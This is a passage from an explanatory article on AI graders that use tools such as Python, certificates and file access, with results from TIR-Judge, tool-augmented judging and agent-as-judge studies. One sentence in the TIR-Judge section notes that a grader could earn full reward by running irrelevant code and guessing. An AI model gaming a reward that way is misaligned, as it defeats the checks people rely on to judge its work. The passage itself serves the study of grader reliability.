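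The checker and the code around it can still contain mistakes. LEDA, a library of algorithms, includes a checker for matchings, which are sets of lines in a graph that share no points. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that this checker did not test whether the lines in the matching belonged to the graph.

*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) gives an example of a reading error in ordinary code. A solver reported that a formula could not be made true and supplied a proof, which separate programs then checked. The code that read one checker's output looked for the word "VERIFIED", but that checker reports failure as "NOT VERIFIED", which contains the same word. Valid proofs did not reveal the bug. The researchers found it with a negative control, a bogus proof that should have failed but passed. The next checker they connected could also be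 misread, because it ends with the exit code for success even when the check fails.

### Which stages can these methods check?

Freivalds' test, program checkers and certificates all compare an answer with the query that produced it. They can therefore detect most execution errors, which account for 1.7 of the 11.7 percentage points in the example.

Repeated runs of Freivalds' test can't detect a correct answer to the wrong question. For matrices, AB and BA are usually different. Suppose a task asks for BA and the candidate computes C = AB instead. If the grader makes the same mistake and tests whether AB = C, the candidate will pass however many random vectors the grader draws. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) similarly notes that no checker can detect errors that entered the input before the algorithm started.

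An audit of CertiBlock, which checks optimised versions of programs in the teaching language Scratch, found related errors. According to *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026), no bug in the 5,352 lines of untrusted code in its optimiser and test harness can cause a false acceptance, because the checker recomputes every fact. The false acceptances in the audit occurred because the checker had failed to recompute some aspects of a program's observable behaviour, so in effect it had tested a narrower condition than whether the original and optimised programs behave alike.

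Certificates can reduce routing and reading errors if fixed software, rather than the language model, decides the verdict. The software checks each certificate itself and accepts a candidate only if the certificate is valid. A skipped call then produces "no result" instead of an acceptance, and the language model has no tool output to misread. In the example, only the 4.5 points from encoding would remain. If one candidate in five is correct and the grader still passes 90% of those, one accepted candidate in six would be wrong. This arrangement works only for tasks where a correct answer has a certificate, which excludes the council's question about whether to keep its library open on Sundays.

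A developer can extend the negative control to the whole grader by mixing in candidates that are known to be wrong. If 59 of 500 such candidates pass, the false acceptance rate for candidates of that kind is probably between 9% and 15%, including false acceptances caused by encoding errors. The developer has to know what the task means to choose candidates that are wrong, and the result doesn't identify which of the other accepted candidates are wrong.

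## Do graders with tools judge better than graders without them?

Researchers test whether a tool improves a grader's verdicts overall by giving graders the same labelled candidates with and without the tool. The error rates of the separate stages don't show this, because calls that correct some verdicts can spoil others. The test results depend heavily on whether the model has learned to use the tool and on what it judges.

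### How TIR-Judge learned to use Python

TIR-Judge, the grader from the letter-counting case, was trained on about 26,000 judging tasks in mathematics, programming, general reasoning, instruction following, helpfulness and safety. For many of the mathematics and instruction-following tasks, Xu and colleagues had several models write answers, then labelled the answers using a program or a known solution.

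Each round of reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. The current model judges the same task eight times and can run code each time.
2. Each transcript earns a reward R = C × (0.1 + 0.9U). C is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the output has the right format, all the code runs without errors and the model makes at most three calls, and 0 otherwise.
3. Training makes transcripts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The two successes then get a weight of +1.73 and the failures −0.58, which are their distances from the average in standard deviations. If all eight verdicts are right, or all are wrong, training skips the task.

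The reward doesn't measure whether the code tests the right thing. With two candidates, a grader that runs a valid but irrelevant program and then guesses earns the full reward half the time. A relevant program should still earn more on average.

TIR-Judge has two versions. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitates about 10,000 successful transcripts from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then goes through reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero learns from its own transcripts instead of a teacher's. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it produces four transcripts per task, and the researchers keep a short, correct one where possible. They fine-tune the original model on these transcripts, apply reinforcement learning again, and repeat the cycle. Training the 8B model cost about $690 without a teacher and $340 with one.

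The right reward may depend on the task. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether an agent has completed a task in a graphical interface. The judge can send a probe to gather evidence before deciding, and the reward penalizes wrong verdicts more heavily if it did not probe. TIR-Judge's reward, by contrast, discourages tool calls on safety and helpfulness prompts. Both rewards are meant to teach the model when to call a tool, which ARBITER did not learn from being rewarded for its verdicts alone.

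### The same model before and after training

The table shows the accuracy of the starting model, Qwen3-8B, and its two trained versions. The grader scores each candidate separately and is right if the better candidate gets the higher score. A tie earns half a point.

| Test | No tool | Tool, no training | TIR-Judge-Zero | TIR-Judge-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 57.4% | 34.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
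| IFBench (varied instructions) | 55.9% | 27.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% |
| MATH | 64.2% | 72.4% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| CodeJudgeBench (programs) | 54.9% | 45.9% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| RewardBench (mixed) | 79.2% | 78.0% | 81.4% | 81.0% |

Access to Python helped the untrained model on MATH but made it much worse at judging whether answers followed instructions. Its score there was 34.0%, below the 50% it would have got by giving every candidate the same score. Either the model often preferred the worse candidate, or it often failed to return a usable score. Faulty code doesn't seem to explain the drop, since Xu and colleagues found syntax errors at a rate of only 4.95% and formatting errors at 0.97%. Unfinished runs are a possible cause, because the researchers also report that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made too many tool calls and never reached a verdict.

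The drop also depends on the form of the question. When Qwen3-8B saw both candidates together and had to choose one, the tool raised its accuracy on IFEval from 58.4% to 60.8%.

A stronger model can benefit from tools without special training. When scoring responses separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 63.9% to 73.5% on IFEval with access to a code interpreter. However, it fell from 53.3% to 47.9% on CodeJudgeBench, which tests how well models judge programs. The drop is plausible because testing a program requires suitable inputs and the correct output for each, while checking an IFEval instruction about capitals takes one line of code.

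### Is the gain from the tool or from the training?

The difference between 34.0% and 83.0% reflects both practice at judging and practice with Python. Some of the improvement clearly doesn't need the tool. On the safety part of RM-Bench, another test of judges, Qwen3-8B chose correctly between two candidates 88.6% of the time and TIR-Judge-Zero did so 93.9% of the time, although the training reward discouraged tool calls on safety prompts. On the other parts, the gain was 9.0 points in mathematics, 7.4 in programming and 1.5 in chat.

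To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained another grader on the same data with code execution disabled. The grader with the tool was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only grader did slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench. This comparison, the most informative in the paper, shows that the tool contributes to the gains on reasoning and instruction following, and that training with it may slightly reduce accuracy elsewhere.

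The paper's headline gains of up to 7.7% are harder to interpret, because the text-only judges in that comparison came from other groups and had different training data. Model size matters too. RRM-32B is a text-only judge with four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge-Zero. The two were close when choosing between two candidates on PPE Correctness, a five-part collection that includes IFEval and MATH: RRM-32B averaged 75.3% and TIR-Judge-Zero 75.7%. RRM-32B scored higher on four of the five parts, and TIR-Judge-Zero's higher average came entirely from IFEval, where it scored 80.8% against 60.2%. The larger model's size apparently made up for its lack of a tool except on IFEval, where a short program can check the instructions.

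A better grader can also improve a system's final answers. Xu and colleagues had several models write 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most common answer was correct on four problems, while the answer the 8B TIR-Judge-Zero picked in a knockout tournament was correct on 13. For Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before answering, the most common answer was correct on 26 and TIR-Judge-Zero's pick on 25. The grader therefore helped a lot when correct answers were in the minority, but it didn't help a model that was already usually right.

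### Tools added by prompting

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gives existing models tools without further training. A language model first answers fixed questions about each candidate, such as whether it contains mathematics that needs careful checking. The system then runs the matching tools, and the model chooses between the two candidates based on the results. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary grader instead.

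The grader has three tools. The fact checker splits a text into single claims and searches the web for each. The code checker uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run its own tests. The mathematics checker uses the same interpreter with instructions to verify calculations. It is separate because early tests suggested that the code checker did not work well on mathematics. The interpreter can do the arithmetic in either case, so the difference is in how the model uses it.

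The table shows how often the graders agreed with the reference labels. The "simple" prompt only asks which answer is better, while the more detailed ArenaHard prompt tells the grader to write its own answer first.

| Test | Grader | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (planted factual errors) | GPT-4o, simple | 63% | 81% |
| LongFact | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| APPS (hard programming problems) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple | 31% | 71% |
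| APPS | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On LongFact, the better prompt alone raised agreement by 15 points, and adding the tools then raised it by only two more. Someone who tested only the simple prompt would have credited the tools with a gain of 18 points.

On APPS, all the graders without tools did worse than chance, probably because they favoured the style of the wrong programs, which GPT-4 had written. Running the code overcame this bias, so the large gain is partly due to an unusually low starting point. Even so, 72% is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

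The tools did not consistently help graders on a set of 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Graders with tools agreed with the labels only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt did better without tools. Because the wrong answers in this set came from GPT-4o, a grader built on the same model may misread a problem in the same way and then have Python calculate the wrong thing, which would be an error of encoding.

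On easy programming problems, agreement fell by up to nine points. Graders based on GPT-4 models were already right more than 97% of the time, so there was little to gain. In general, suppose a grader is right with probability b without the tool. If the tool corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share h of its correct verdicts, accuracy changes by

(1 − b)c − bh.

If a grader's accuracy without the tool is b = 0.97, a tool that corrected every error would still lower accuracy if it made more than about 3% of the correct verdicts wrong. At b = 0.6, that threshold rises to two thirds.

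Falling back on the ordinary grader is therefore useful. On chat and safety tasks outside the tools' intended areas, the system fell back 73.9% of the time, and agreement dropped by no more than about two points. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of the errors it made on these tasks after using tools. In nine of them, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. For example, it checked the facts in answers to a dangerous request when it should have preferred a refusal.

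The fixed sequence of steps mattered as well. When GPT-4o had a code interpreter and web search but no fixed steps, agreement did not noticeably improve on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, the software couldn't read many of its verdicts because of their format. However, a grader with the same steps and no tools would be a better control, because the extra prompts could help by themselves.

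Themis, a tool-augmented reward model from 2023, also used a code interpreter and web search. It needed a modified architecture and its own training, which ruled out closed commercial models. When Findeis and colleagues ran it on their data, it agreed with the labels 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its code tool requires unit tests, which most of this data lacked, and the researchers say mistakes in their set-up may also have contributed.

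### A language model, code, or both as the source of reward

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three graders by training agents on their verdicts. The paper's system, Agent World Model, generates small simulated services, such as an online shop, each with a database and tools for an agent. It also writes code for every task that checks the agent's work by comparing the database before and after.

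The first grader is a language model that reads the record of the agent's actions. The second is the checking code alone, which also checks the agent's final answer. The third is GPT-5, which receives both the record and the code's results. The system runs the code every time, so GPT-5 doesn't decide whether to use it.

The researchers trained Qwen3 agents of three sizes with each grader and tested them on other benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests function calls, and τ²-bench tests customer service conversations. The table gives the agents' scores:

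| Source of reward | BFCLv3: 4B | 8B | 14B | τ²-bench: 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 36.7 |
| Language model alone | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| Code alone | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Both | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 22.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

The combined grader produced the best agent in every column. Training with either source alone made the 14B agent worse at τ²-bench. On a third benchmark, MCP-Universe, the combined grader came first for the two larger agents and tied with the language model for the smallest.

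The paper concludes that code alone improves on a language model alone, but its results don't support this very well. Code alone did worse in 8 of 12 comparisons, counting the scores for four attempts at τ²-bench.

Code alone can reject correct work when the simulated service malfunctions. Suppose an agent correctly asks the shop to cancel an order, but a bug or time-out stops the database from recording the change. The code finds the order still active and returns a failure. A language model that also reads the agent's actions can recognise that the request was correct. Environment errors affected about 4% of training attempts.

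In the published formula, the agent's reward is 1 if the combined grader judges the task complete, 0.1 if it judges the task partly complete, and 0 if it reports an agent failure or an "environment error". Code alone gives no partial reward, so the better training results may come partly from a more informative scale.

These scores measure the agents, so they are only indirect evidence of the verdicts' accuracy. Wang and colleagues also used the combined method to judge 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1 was consistent on about 91% of the attempts, so its verdicts were fairly stable, but they could still have been wrong.

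### Calculating and obtaining evidence

Across these comparisons, tools helped most with checks that a program can do, such as counting words, redoing a calculation or running code. The choice of tests probably exaggerates this pattern, because the reference labels often come from such checks. For example, a program can label whether a response follows an instruction to use capitals, and a grader with Python can write nearly the same program. There is no equally clear label for whether a letter sounds friendly, so a tool has less chance to show a benefit there.

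In most of these tests, the grader already has the whole candidate in front of it. Python adds reliable calculation, which a larger model or longer reasoning might partly replace. But a grader may need evidence that isn't in its input, such as the contents of a spreadsheet or the current state of a database, and more reasoning can't supply that. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this missing evidence its main argument for graders that carry out their own checks. The survey compares five such graders on three common benchmarks and finds uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, and the survey calls for tests of how reliably a grader seeks evidence.

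*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to this, with newer models. Agents carried out 24 investment-banking tasks and produced spreadsheets, slides and other documents. Two bankers then judged the work against 2,464 criteria, such as whether a figure followed from its inputs. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

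The researchers' own grader, Gandalf, has a terminal and can open the files, run code and use the same tools as the agent. It works on a copy and can't alter the original. They compared it with three others:

- AutoRubric reads the full record of the agent's actions but can't open the files.
- Archipelago receives text extracted from the changed files.
- Agent-as-a-Judge locates and reads files in a planned sequence of steps.

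The main measure is an F1 score for unmet criteria, which is high only if a grader finds most of the failures and raises few false alarms. A grader that passed everything would be right on 66.3% of the criteria but have an F1 of zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf scored 0.864 at a fifth of the cost of the strongest alternative, which scored 0.852. With GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf led by more than 0.12, again at lower cost.

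This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opening the files. Gandalf also receives written guidance about the field and judges about half of a task's criteria in one session, while AutoRubric and Archipelago use a separate model call for each criterion. Archipelago came close to Gandalf on the banking tasks using only extracted text, so direct access to the files may matter less for accuracy than the comparison suggests.

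On OpenClaw, a private set of personal productivity tasks, Gandalf scored 0.955 and the best alternative scored 0.934. The ranking of the alternatives changed, with AutoRubric now close to the top and Archipelago falling behind. Much of the result in such tasks may consist of actions like sending an email. AutoRubric reads a record that includes the calls for those actions and their outputs, so a grader may not need its own tools to check them.
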